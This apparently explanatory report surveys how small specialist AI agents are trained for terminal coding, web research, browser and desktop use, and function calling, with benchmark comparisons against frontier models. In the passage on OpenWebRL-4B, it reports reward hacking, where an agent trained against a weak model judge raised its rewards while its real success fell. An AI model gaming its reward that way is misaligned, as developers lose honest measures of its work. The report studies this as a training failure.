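The 9B specialist's headline score of 33.0% is on version 2.0, which is older and partly faulty. Ivison and colleagues used that version because most earlier agents have scores on it. They ran it on Daytona, a commercial sandbox service, but ran the comparison of 13 datasets in containers on their own machines, which was cheaper.

The choice of sandbox affects the score because every task has a time limit, which covers both the time spent installing software and the time the model spends writing. Daytona often installs software faster, so fewer attempts run out of time. This probably explains why the untrained 9B model scored slightly higher on version 2.0 (21.0%) than on version 2.1 (20.5%), even though the corrections in version 2.1 raised most other agents' scores. The model scored below 33% on version 2.1 whichever of the 13 datasets it was trained on.

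Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task the same eight-hour limit, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. Older scores still depend partly on the speed of the computers used.

### Parity with small closed models

On version 2.0, the 9B specialist scored 33.0%, compared with 29.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model that Anthropic released in October 2025, and 31.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The specialist is on par with both models, since its score has an error of nearly 3 points.

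Even parity depends on the harness. Where the public leaderboard listed a closed model in several harnesses, Ivison and colleagues preferred two simple, general-purpose ones, but a model can score much higher in its own company's harness. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-5.4 mini's score on version 2.0 as 37.8% in one of the simple harnesses and 57.8% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Haiku might gain in the same way. When Ivison and colleagues ran Haiku in an early version of their own harness, it solved 60.8% of Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 57.2% for the June version of the specialist.

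The same recipe produced very different gains at different sizes.

| Size | Untrained, version 2.0 | Trained, version 2.0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.5% | 9.4% | 7.9 |
| 4B | 16.5% | 25.1% | 8.6 |
| 9B | 21.0% | 33.0% | 12.0 |
| 27B | 42.7% | 44.9% | 2.2 |

The trained 27B model matches MiniMax-M2.7 (45.1%) and Kimi K2.5 (43.2%), open general models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. But its base model, Qwen 3.6 27B, was already about as good as Kimi K2.5, so the match here came almost entirely from Alibaba's general training rather than the specialized training.

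Results from training by imitation also show how much depends on the base model. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the older Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recordings of a stronger model at work, which raised its score on version 2.0 from 7.5% to 26.2%. This gain of almost 19 points is larger than the 12 points that reinforcement learning added to the 9B specialist. The 9B model still scores higher, but much of its lead comes from its higher starting score.

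### Larger gains at 27 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues suspected that Qwen 3.6 27B improved so little because Alibaba had already trained it extensively. Fan, Yu and colleagues at Tencent improved the same model much more in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), raising its score on version 2.1 by 14.4 points, to 71.5%.

They attribute this to harder tasks. They began with 47,678 public command-line environments and removed those that failed checks of quality or solvability, or were too easy for Claude Opus 5. To keep a task, they required that Opus 5 fail at least half its attempts and take at least 30 turns on average. This left 127 tasks, and they added new ones that met the same standard to reach 500. A group of AI agents then rewrote each task up to 15 times, making it longer, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. Each new version had to come with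 a reference solution that passed the tests, and an empty solution had to fail them. In training, the model moved on from a task only when it passed more than six of eight attempts.

Fan and colleagues compared this with two other ways of making tasks harder, using the same number of tasks and the same model to write them. Writing new tasks around the agent's observed weaknesses gave 62.9%, and merging several tasks into one gave 60.0%. All three figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest score among about 20 checkpoints tested on the benchmark itself.

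The 71.5% is also not comparable with Tmax's scores. Fan and colleagues gave each task four hours, 32 processor cores and 48 gigabytes of memory, and they used Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness. Their reported gain implies that the model scored about 57% before training. In Ivison and colleagues' June tests, the untrained model scored 40.5% on the same version of the benchmark. The difference in set-up may therefore affect the score as much as the training does.

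Still, with generous limits, a 27-billion-parameter specialist that fits on a single server processor roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7 in September 2026. Snorkel AI lists Opus 4.7, a frontier model from April 2026, at 68.9% in the same harness, with an error of 2.8 points.

### The gap to the frontier

In September 2026 OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI. That is 16 points above Tencent's specialist and about three times the best score in the comparison of 13 datasets.

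Version 2.1 also understates the difference, because its tasks have become too easy to show how the best models differ. When the harder version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench was released, six models that had scored 75% to 84% on version 2.1 scored 14% to 34%. GLM 5.2, a large open model, scored 5.1%. A 9B agent that solves under a third of the version 2.1 tasks would probably solve almost none of the version 3.0 tasks. On version 4.1, the current version in late November 2026, the leading system scored 71.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored 65.8%.

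## Searching the web and writing up the findings

A deep research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading what it finds and searching again. It ends with a short answer, such as a name or a date, or a report that cites its sources. A verifier can compare a short answer with the known one. Reports are harder to grade, and developers often have a language model check them against a rubric, a list of what a good report on the question should contain.

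A coding agent can work in containers on its developers' own machines, but a research agent usually sends its queries to a commercial search service, which charges for them and limits how many it accepts per second. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a December 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a single attempt often takes more than 100 searches and that one training run can generate about 10 million.

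### From Wikipedia to the live web

Some developers avoided the problem by having the agent search a fixed collection. Search-R1, from 2025, practiced searching a snapshot of Wikipedia. According to *Long-MDR* (2026), its reward depended only on the outcome, as the coding agents' did. A stored collection costs almost nothing to query and returns the same pages every time, so researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. But *DR Tulu 2* notes that agents trained on ready-made local collections often did worse than agents trained with live search. The questions were also limited, mostly to short facts about particular people, places or things.

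Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba, was trained with a commercial search service. Its developers used software to generate many difficult research problems. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model first imitated worked examples and was then trained by reinforcement learning. The developers averaged its scores over three runs and described the test environment as unstable, a persistent problem with live search.

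The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) focused on long reports. *DR Tulu* (2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter agent whose developers kept revising the rubrics during training. According to Ai2's 2025 blog post of the same name, an updated version matched or outperformed Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Tongyi DeepResearch on core benchmarks. Search fees alone were about $5,000 per training run.

### A local corpus built around the questions

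For the successor, DR-Tulu2-4B, Chen and colleagues went back to local search but changed how they built the collection. Their method, DR-Anything, starts with a set of documents, such as companies' financial filings, and some seeds, which can be names, facts, user queries or documents that users have clicked on. As few as 100 seeds are enough. A research agent explores the documents from each seed, gathering information that the model in training will not be given, and uses it to write a question and a verifier for the answer.

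If the seed is a shipping company's name, the agent might read several years of filings and find that one division lost money twice, for different reasons. The question could be which division lost money twice and what caused each loss. The verifier would check the answer for the division's name and both causes.

The filings alone would be a poor substitute for the web, where a search also returns news stories, pages about rival companies and pages that are wrong. DR-Anything therefore predicts the queries an agent working on the question is likely to issue, fetches web pages for them once, and adds those pages to the local corpus. Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2* describes some of these pages as distractors, which make the search more like a real web search.

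After that, training needs no more web searches. The model has a search tool and a terminal, where it can open a page and run ordinary commands, such as one that finds every line containing a given word. Goodtech reports that the local search uses BM25, a simple method that ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Chen and colleagues report search fees of $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web, a 260-fold saving. The average wait for search results per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. The 260-fold saving applies only to search fees, which exclude the cost of the processors used for training and the language model that writes the questions.

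Local search also removes the limit on requests. Ai2 assumes that live search is capped at 300 requests per second. At that rate, 10 million queries take more than nine hours, however many processors are used.

Chen and colleagues built three environments, one each for general web search, financial filings and scientific literature. They trained Qwen3.5-4B in them by reinforcement learning alone, with no recordings of a stronger model's work. Each attempt could use up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of context. Ai2 says earlier open research agents had 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some were limited to as few as 10 tool calls.

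Such long attempts can be hard for a small model to start with. *Long-MDR*, whose agent also handles images, identifies early exposure to long attempts as a source of wasted training. Its training begins with a teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts and gradually moves to longer tasks. Qwen3.5-4B probably managed without a teacher because it already succeeded often enough to learn from its own attempts. It averaged 30.8 on ten research benchmarks before any special training.

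### Practice in simulation, tests on the live web

Training in simulation is of little use if the agent then struggles with real search engines, and earlier work had found this problem. Chen and colleagues trained some agents in simulation and others on the live web, across the three domains, and compared them on the live web.

| Training | Average accuracy on the live web |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
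| Live web search | 35.4% |
| Simulated search | 38.2% |

The agents trained in simulation did better by less than 3 points, so Chen and colleagues reasonably claim only that the two methods match. The result is still strong evidence that a research agent doesn't have to practice on the live web.

The choice of pages seems to explain part of the difference from earlier local training. Chen and colleagues changed only the corpus and kept the same questions, and training with the added web pages gave better results than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. An agent that searches Wikipedia for a detail from a company's accounts will often find nothing useful, however well it words the query, so it gets little practice at distinguishing good queries from bad ones.

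More surprisingly, training with a weaker retriever (the program that picks which pages to return) produced an agent that searched more persistently and was more accurate on the live web than training with a stronger "dense" one. A dense retriever matches pages by meaning, so a query about cars can find a page that only mentions automobiles. A retriever that matches words may miss that page, so the agent has to try again with different wording. Training with poor results probably teaches the agent to keep searching after the first few attempts fail.

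This may also help with a weakness in the usual training. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on research tasks only marginally improves understanding of long texts. It suggests this is because most rewarded attempts are short ones, in which the model made good early choices and found the evidence quickly. Training then does little to reward good work late in a long search. The paper proposes turning the agent's past searches into questions about many documents at once, training on those, and then returning to research tasks. A weaker retriever may have a similar effect by making quick successes rarer, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

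### Level with a general model a hundred times larger

Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026) lists Ai2's measurements for the finished agent and the models it was compared with.

| Model | Total parameters | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the base model | 4B | 30.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, with summarizer | 30B | 39.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B | 40.8 |
| DR-Tulu2-4B | 4B | 49.3 |
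| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 | not public | 52.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not public | 67.9 |

Training raised the average score by 18.5 points, and scores rose on all ten benchmarks, by 5.7 to 28.2 points. The agent ended 0.9 points below Qwen3.5-397B, a general model from the same family with nearly 100 times as many parameters. That difference could easily be chance, since the sampling error on each average would be about 0.9 points if each benchmark had 300 questions. As of December 2026, this is among the clearest cases of a small model reaching parity with a large open one, because it started nearly 20 points behind.

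Some of DR-Tulu2-4B's 9.7-point lead over Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open research agent, probably comes from progress in base models, since Tongyi is more than a year older. But Tongyi had the advantage of a second model that summarized web pages for it, while DR-Tulu2-4B read the pages itself. The difference in size is also smaller than it looks, because Tongyi is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, while DR-Tulu2-4B uses all 4 billion.

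Training a small model for search is not enough by itself to match Tongyi. Chen and colleagues also compared their agent with three other open 4-billion-parameter research agents, and all three had lower average scores than Tongyi. QUEST-4B and ABSeeker-4B were trained with live search, and LiteResearcher-4B was trained with a local collection.

The small model remains well behind the best closed models. GPT-5, about 16 months old by then, still scored 2.7 points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, scored 18.6 points higher, and training had closed almost exactly half of the small model's original gap to it. OpenAI had stronger models by December 2026, so the full gap to the frontier is probably larger.

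The average also hides a wide range of scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DR-Tulu2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | practical tasks that take several steps | 78.7 |
| FinSearchComp | finding financial data | 57.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | finding every part of a long answer | 57.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | hard-to-find facts in a fixed collection | 53.1 |
| SEAL-0 | questions with conflicting search results | 46.8 |
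| BrowseComp | hard-to-find facts on the live web | 44.6 |
| HSCodeComp | finding the customs code for a product | 41.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | written reports, graded by rubric | 41.3 |
| FrontierScience-Research | research problems in science | 39.0 |
| HLE | expert-level exam questions | 31.7 |

The agent does best on GAIA and worst on expert exam questions and research problems, where finding the right page is often only part of the work. Its reports are also weak, with a rubric score of 41.3. The scores show that a model can have a good average and still fail most of the questions on several tests. They don't show how far behind the small model is on each task, because some tests are harder than others for every model.

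### Why search may suit small models

A model with 4 billion parameters can store far fewer facts than one with 400 billion, but this matters less for a research agent because it gets its facts from documents. The small model has to learn how to word a query, when to open a page, when to doubt it and when to stop searching. These skills are much the same whether the subject is a shipping company or a protein.

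The gains outside each training domain fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues trained the model in one environment after another (general web, then science, then finance, according to Local Model Watch). Its average score kept rising as they added science and finance, and it improved on benchmarks both inside and outside those subjects. According to Ai2, as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task. By contrast, what Peng and colleagues' Django expert learned about one codebase did not help it in another.

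But the gains are all on research tasks. Science and finance questions use the same search tool and call for the same kind of reading, so improvement on them is weak evidence about whether the agent also became better at programming or lost some of its older abilities. According to Local Model Watch, Ai2 does not intend the model for general coding, or for agent work that relies only on knowledge stored in its parameters.

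Reading long documents may also depend less on model size than it seems. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model, with about 3 billion active at a time, to read long documents in slices. The model processes at most 8,000 tokens at once and can hand parts of the job to fresh copies of itself. On OOLONG-synth, which tests counting and comparison across a long text, it scored 56% on documents of 80,000 tokens, against 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which received the whole document at once. The small model trailed 46% to 56% at 160,000 tokens, and the two were level again at 320,000. Each score comes from only 30 questions and has an error of about 9 points, so the results support, at most, the claim that the two models are roughly level.

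Sandlund's model learned by imitating examples that frontier models had helped generate. When Sandlund added reinforcement learning, the model settled on simpler strategies and performed worse. A good procedure can apparently make up for a small context, but a small model may not find that procedure by trial and error.

A research agent needs more than access to documents. It must know enough about a subject to choose promising queries, notice when two sources disagree and combine what it has read into an answer. If access were all that mattered, GPT-6.1 Sol would not be nearly 19 points ahead. The evidence suggests that search helps a small model make up for missing facts much more than for weak judgment.

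Lack of facts may be the more important barrier to misuse, and search lowers it. Local Model Watch estimates that DR-Tulu2-4B needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Ai2 lists phishing, impersonation, misleading reports and help with harmful research among the risks. It advises anyone who deploys the agent to screen for targeted deception and to check that each citation supports its claim, but someone who downloads the model to do harm can skip both steps.

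## Operating browsers and desktop software

A computer-use agent works through the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. At each step it receives a screenshot, writes its reasoning and issues an action, such as clicking a given point, typing or scrolling. OpenWebRL-4B, a web agent from Yang and colleagues, has 13 actions, including one that ends the attempt and delivers its answer. The skill is narrow, but these actions work on almost any website, so the agent can reach much more than an agent that specializes in one codebase can.

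Suppose an agent has to find waterproof walking boots in size 9 for under $100. It clicks the search box, types a query, opens the results and sets the filters. A click slightly off target may do nothing, and the next screenshot may look just like the last one. Yang and colleagues therefore have the browser return a line of text after each action, such as a message that a click did not open a new page or that a field contains something other than what the agent typed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Xlang Lab, presents an agent that works without this feedback and receives only screenshots.

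Rewards are harder to define here than in software repair. The developers of a web agent cannot look inside a shop's database, so they have to judge success from the screen and the agent's answer. The screen can mislead them, for example by showing boots at $95 even though the agent never chose a size. Prices and stock also change, so a stored answer soon goes out of date.

Tasks in desktop software are easier to check, because the developers control the whole machine. If the task is to turn on auto-save every three minutes, a program can read the setting afterwards. But the developers still cannot tell from that result which of several dozen clicks helped.

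### Practice on live websites, with a model as judge

Yang and colleagues took the training tasks for OpenWebRL-4B from a public collection of 292,000 web tasks. They removed tasks that overlapped with their benchmarks, used unstable websites or nearly duplicated other tasks, which left about 2,200 for reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the model learned to imitate 412 recordings of tasks from the same collection.

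During training, GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had succeeded, based on the task, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the actions with the browser's messages. A success earned a reward of 1 and a failure earned 0. An attempt that ended because of repeated malformed commands earned −1. A typical training run needed about 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545, or a little over a cent each.

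A poor judge can ruin the training. When Yang and colleagues used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the agent's training rewards went up while its success rate on the benchmark went down. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts labelled by GPT-4.1. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, and the agent trained with it did about as well as the original, averaging 68.3% against 68.4%. But a verdict that matches GPT-4.1's can still be wrong, and in a separate collection of attempts by other agents, about 27% of those the small judge passed were labelled failures. Those attempts lacked the browser messages included in the judge's usual input, so it probably made fewer mistakes when used to train the agent.

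The benchmark scores also come from model judges, GPT-4o or o4-mini. The agent did not train against either judge, so its gains are unlikely to come mostly from learning to get higher scores without doing the tasks better, though some of them could.

### One screenshot and a long written memory

Screenshots take up a lot of a model's context. A 30-step attempt can overflow even a 64,000-token context if the agent keeps every image. Yang and colleagues keep only the latest screenshot, along with the full text of the agent's earlier reasoning, its actions and the browser's messages. They tested this choice in shorter training runs, with at most 15 steps per attempt.

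| What the agent keeps | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest screenshot and all text | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Latest two screenshots and all text | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| Latest screenshot, no browser messages | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| Latest screenshot, no earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

A second screenshot did not help overall, and it raised the training time from about 240 to 400 processor-hours. Removing the earlier reasoning hurt performance most, apparently because the agent relies on what it wrote about a page once the page is gone. *Qwen-CUA*'s much larger agent keeps up to 20 screenshots, which requires more computation.

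### What OpenWebRL-4B beat

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, the base model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| **OpenWebRL-4B** | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the teacher | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |
| MolmoWeb-8B, an open web agent | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 58.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini computer-use-preview | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
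| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% |

OpenWebRL-4B scores well above other small open agents. It beats MolmoWeb-8B, which learned by imitation from more than 278,000 recordings, by about 32 points on Online-Mind2Web and 22 points on DeepShop, a set of 150 shopping tasks.

The lead over the closed systems is less secure. DeepShop has only 150 tasks, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points, so OpenWebRL-4B is level with Google's agent there. On WebVoyager, which has easier tasks, it trails both Google's agent and GPT-5 by more than 14 points. All the closed systems' scores come from earlier papers. The closed systems in the table also had the advantage of 100 steps per task, while OpenWebRL-4B had at most 30.

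These closed systems were also old by June 2026. OpenAI's computer-use model dates from early 2025, GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's agent from October 2025. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, for *Fara1.5*, a 2026 Microsoft announcement, and it scored 83.4% on Online-Mind2Web. That is 16 points above OpenWebRL-4B, though the two groups graded attempts differently.

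Many of the remaining failures have little to do with model size. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 51 to blocked access or other problems with the website or browser, 27 to poor reasoning or losing track of a requirement, and 13 to misreading the screen or misclicking. The official scores already depend on a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

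### Fara1.5 and the case for imitation

The three Fara1.5 models learned to operate a browser by imitation alone. Awadallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt browser tasks and kept the attempts that model judges rated correct, efficient and suitably careful about consulting the user. These attempts, together with some data on related skills, gave about 2 million training examples, most of them single steps from an attempt.

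| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4, the teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% |

At 4 billion parameters, the agent trained by reinforcement learning beats Fara1.5, which was trained by imitation, by 10 points on Online-Mind2Web but trails it by 7 on WebVoyager. Fara1.5 also starts from a newer base model, Qwen3.5, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better, though it suggests that reinforcement learning needs far fewer recordings. Yang and colleagues also trained their agent to imitate only its own successful attempts, from the same starting point and in the same live setting. Its success rate fell below 30%, while the success rate of the version trained by reinforcement learning rose above 50%.

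Imitation websites have an advantage for tasks that would be risky to practise on real ones, such as sending email or booking a flight. Awadallah and colleagues built six for these tasks, including a mail client and a calendar. Because they control each site's database, a judge can compare its contents before and after an attempt to check that the agent did what the user asked and nothing else. On new tasks in these six sites, Fara1.5-9B averaged 71.8% and GPT-5.4 averaged 79.4%. An older Microsoft agent that had never trained on such sites averaged 18.8%.

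Training a model on copies of websites also improves its performance on the real sites. Awadallah and colleagues copied four real websites and trained a 9B model on the copies. The model scored 83.4% on the originals, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on a small amount of data from other sites.

The small models do much worse on less common tasks. On WebTailBench, a collection of web tasks that other benchmarks underrepresent, Fara1.5-9B reaches the correct final result 32.3% of the time, compared with 45.1% for GPT-5 and 57.4% for GPT-5.4. Yet the same 9B model scores above GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, so a small agent can evidently match an older frontier model on popular websites and still do worse on less common tasks.

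### Desktop agents

The main desktop benchmark is OSWorld. It includes tasks in office programs, an image editor, a mail client and a code editor, as well as tasks that use several programs at once. OSWorld-Verified is its corrected version.

In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model generate desktop tasks and a program to check each one. They ran each checker in a real sandbox and revised it until it worked. They first trained the agent to imitate about 1,000 recordings, then its own successful attempts with the redundant steps removed.

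The last stage used the model's failures. Xue and colleagues found the first step where a failed attempt departed from a successful one at the same or a similar task. They trained the model to prefer the better action at that step, and to stop and reconsider at the step after a mistake. This is preference training on stored attempts. They left full reinforcement learning with live attempts mostly to future work.

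EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1%, compared with 30.6% for its base model and 38.1% for the general 235-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family. OpenCUA-72B, a specialist model nine times the size of EvoCUA-8B, scored about the same, at 45.0%.

In the 32-billion-parameter version, the largest single gain, 4.8 points, came from simply giving the agent a better set of actions. For example, it could now hold down Shift while clicking, which some spreadsheet tasks require.

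Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComputerSD*, added reinforcement learning to EvoCUA-8B and tried to solve the problem of rewards that come only at the end. After each click, a second model compares the screens before and after, judges whether the click helped and writes advice on what the agent should have done. The training program then recalculates how probable each token of the agent's response would have been if the agent had seen the advice:

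δ = log p(token | history, advice) − log p(token | history)

If the advice raises a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.60, δ is log 1.5, or about +0.41, which is a reason to encourage that token. Training gives this signal more weight if the second model also judged the click helpful and less if the two disagree, then adds the result to the usual GRPO update. The finished agent works without the advice, but the method still depends on a strong teacher because the second model learned its judgments from Kimi K3, a much larger model.

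| EvoCUA-8B | All 361 tasks | 222 tasks used in training | 139 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 41.3% | 47.3% | 31.6% |
| With GRPO alone | 43.8% | 52.2% | 30.2% |
| With ComputerSD | 47.9% | 55.7% | 35.4% |

The headline score of 47.9% is inflated because the agent practised on 222 of the test tasks. The held-out tasks, which come from the web browser and multi-program categories, are a better measure. On those tasks, GRPO alone did not help, and ComputerSD's gain of 3.8 points is small enough to be partly chance. Du and colleagues measured the starting model, EvoCUA-8B, at 41.3% over three runs. That is nearly 5 points below its published score from a single run, which removes its lead over OpenCUA-72B.

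Training for a single program can do more. In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) gave EvoCUA-8B and a stronger model the same tasks in one program and collected the ones only the stronger model solved. They used EvoCUA-8B's mistakes to write similar tasks, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for that program. With one adapter for each of eight OSWorld categories, EvoCUA-8B's average score rose from 50.7% to 62.2%.

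The small agent scored 82.1% on tasks in GIMP, an image editor, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 69.2%. That lead is uncertain because the scores imply there were only 26 GIMP tasks. On spreadsheet tasks, the agent scored 41.1%, well below Claude's 74.5%.

### The desktop frontier in August 2026

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026, puts these scores in perspective.

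| Model | Kind | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed, general | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed, general | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | specialist, 35B | April 2026 | 80.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open, general | April 2026 | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed, general | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| EvoCUA-8B | specialist, 8B | January 2026 | 46.1% |
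| OpenCUA-72B | specialist, 72B | October 2025 | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed, general | July 2025 | 43.9% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | closed, specialist | July 2025 | 31.3% |

The two closed models below EvoCUA-8B in the table are from the first half of 2025. EvoCUA-8B was 17 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it came out, and by August 2026 it was 40 points behind the best model. Du and colleagues cite research from August 2026, yet the strongest closed model in their comparison is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Small desktop agents also do worse on OpenComputer, a newer test discussed later.

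Holo3-35B-A3B, from H Company, is the strongest evidence that specialization works for desktop tasks. It is slightly larger than the small models considered here, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. In April 2026 it was 8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had scored 72.1% the month before, and in August it was within 6 points of the best general model. So the low scores of the 8B agents do not show that desktop work requires a very large model.

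Specialized training also helps large models. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) reports 86.2% for an agent with 397 billion parameters, compared with 73.3% for the general Qwen3.7. Its training used about 40,000 checkable tasks. In the last round, reinforcement learning only raised the score on held-out tasks from 73.4% to 77.0%, so much of the improvement must have come from earlier rounds and from imitation.

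OSWorld-Verified is becoming too easy to separate the best agents. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, *Qwen-CUA*'s agent fully completes only 18.5%.

### Scientific software

*OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to use specialized scientific programs, including a molecular viewer, a mapping system and a proof checker. These programs are a good test of narrow training because general models have seen few examples of their use. A general Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored only 7.7% on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of such work.

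| Model | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with OS-Wizard | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained with OS-Wizard | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general model | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% |
| Humans | 59.8% |

The training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol and two other large models explored the programs, guided by tutorials. They returned to promising points and tried different continuations so that the recordings covered more of each program. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the tasks were complete. The process produced 10,919 recordings with about 55,000 steps in total.

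The agents could also send commands directly to most of the programs. Showing the hydrogen bonds in a molecule takes ten actions through the menus but only one typed command. When Liu, Ding and colleagues trained the 27B model on 20,000 steps from recordings without such commands, it scored 26.6%, compared with 55.0% when trained on the same number of steps from the full mixture. The result therefore only partly reflects skill at operating a screen, because it also depends on knowing each program's command language.

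The 8B model's 4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is within the sampling error, since the scores imply only about 170 tasks, but even matching it is remarkable for a model that started at 6.5%. The 27B model's lead of more than 21 points is too large to be sampling error. These results show that a model trained by imitation can outscore its teacher, although Awadallah and colleagues describe the teacher's score as an upper limit. The students learned only from the teachers' successful attempts, made with access to tutorials, so the recordings were better than the teachers' usual work.

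Reinforcement learning seems to do about as well here. *SCALECUA* (2026) trains desktop agents on automatically checkable tasks and focuses practice on those at the edge of the model's ability. Its 9B agent scores 54.0% on ScienceBoard. Liu, Ding and colleagues report gains between model sizes that imply a score of about 50% for their own version of the same base model, and the difference could easily be chance.

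Liu, Ding and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, so the results do not show how the specialists compare with the strongest general models. General models are also improving quickly on this work. Qwen3.5-27B, from February 2026, scored 5.9% without special training, and Qwen3.8-27B, from August, scored 42.0%, almost level with the 8B specialist.

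## Calling tools and functions

Many programs offer functions, which are named operations that take specified inputs, so an agent can often work without using a screen. A developer describes the functions in the model's prompt, the model writes a call to one of them, and the harness runs the call and returns the result. The agents in the earlier cases also make such calls to repair code or find an answer, but in function calling, developers train and test the model on making the calls themselves.

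Suppose a user wants to know how much 200 euros is in yen, and the model has three functions.

| Function | Inputs |
|---|---|
| get_weather | city (text), day (text) |
| convert_currency | amount (number), source (text), target (text) |
| set_reminder | message (text), time (text) |

The correct call is `convert_currency(amount=200, source="EUR", target="JPY")`. *xLAM* (2024), a paper on Salesforce's family of function-calling models, describes the common mistakes. A model may call a function that isn't on the list, add an input the function doesn't have, or write the amount as text instead of a number. A simple program can catch all of these. Invented values that the user never gave are harder to catch, and the xLAM developers used language models to look for them in their training data.

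### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

The standard test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Its main check parses a call into a syntax tree of function name, inputs and values, and compares the tree with the correct one (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the check ignores differences in formatting but fails a call with a value of the wrong type. For some tasks, the benchmark also runs the call and checks the result. It also includes requests that fit none of the available functions, for which the model should decline to make a call.

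The first version tested single requests, some of which needed several calls at once. Gorilla, the Berkeley project that runs the leaderboard, released version 2 in August 2024 with requests contributed by users. Version 3 added conversations a month later. According to *LoopTool* (2025), conversations make up 1,000 of the benchmark's 4,951 test cases, and the benchmark checks the state of the simulated system after each turn. For example, if a user sets a reminder and then moves it, the benchmark checks that there is now one reminder, set for the new time. Version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

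A high rank on one version of the Berkeley leaderboard is weak evidence of a high rank on the next. Willison (2024), in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, noted in March 2024 that Berkeley's own Gorilla model was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten. By September, Gorilla ranked 22nd on version 2. Newer models had overtaken it, but the test had changed too. *xLAM* reports that version 2 offered twice as many functions per request on average and required half as many calls, which made choosing the right function more important.

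### The first small specialists

The xLAM developers trained models with 1 to 141 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by preference training. They generated 60,000 examples for the imitation stage from 3,673 real functions, keeping only those that had a valid format, ran without errors and matched the request. Their table of version 2 results from 3 September 2024 includes these models.

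| Rank | Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xLAM-8x22b-r | 141B | 87.3% |
| 2 | GPT-4 (January 2024), prompted | not public | 85.8% |
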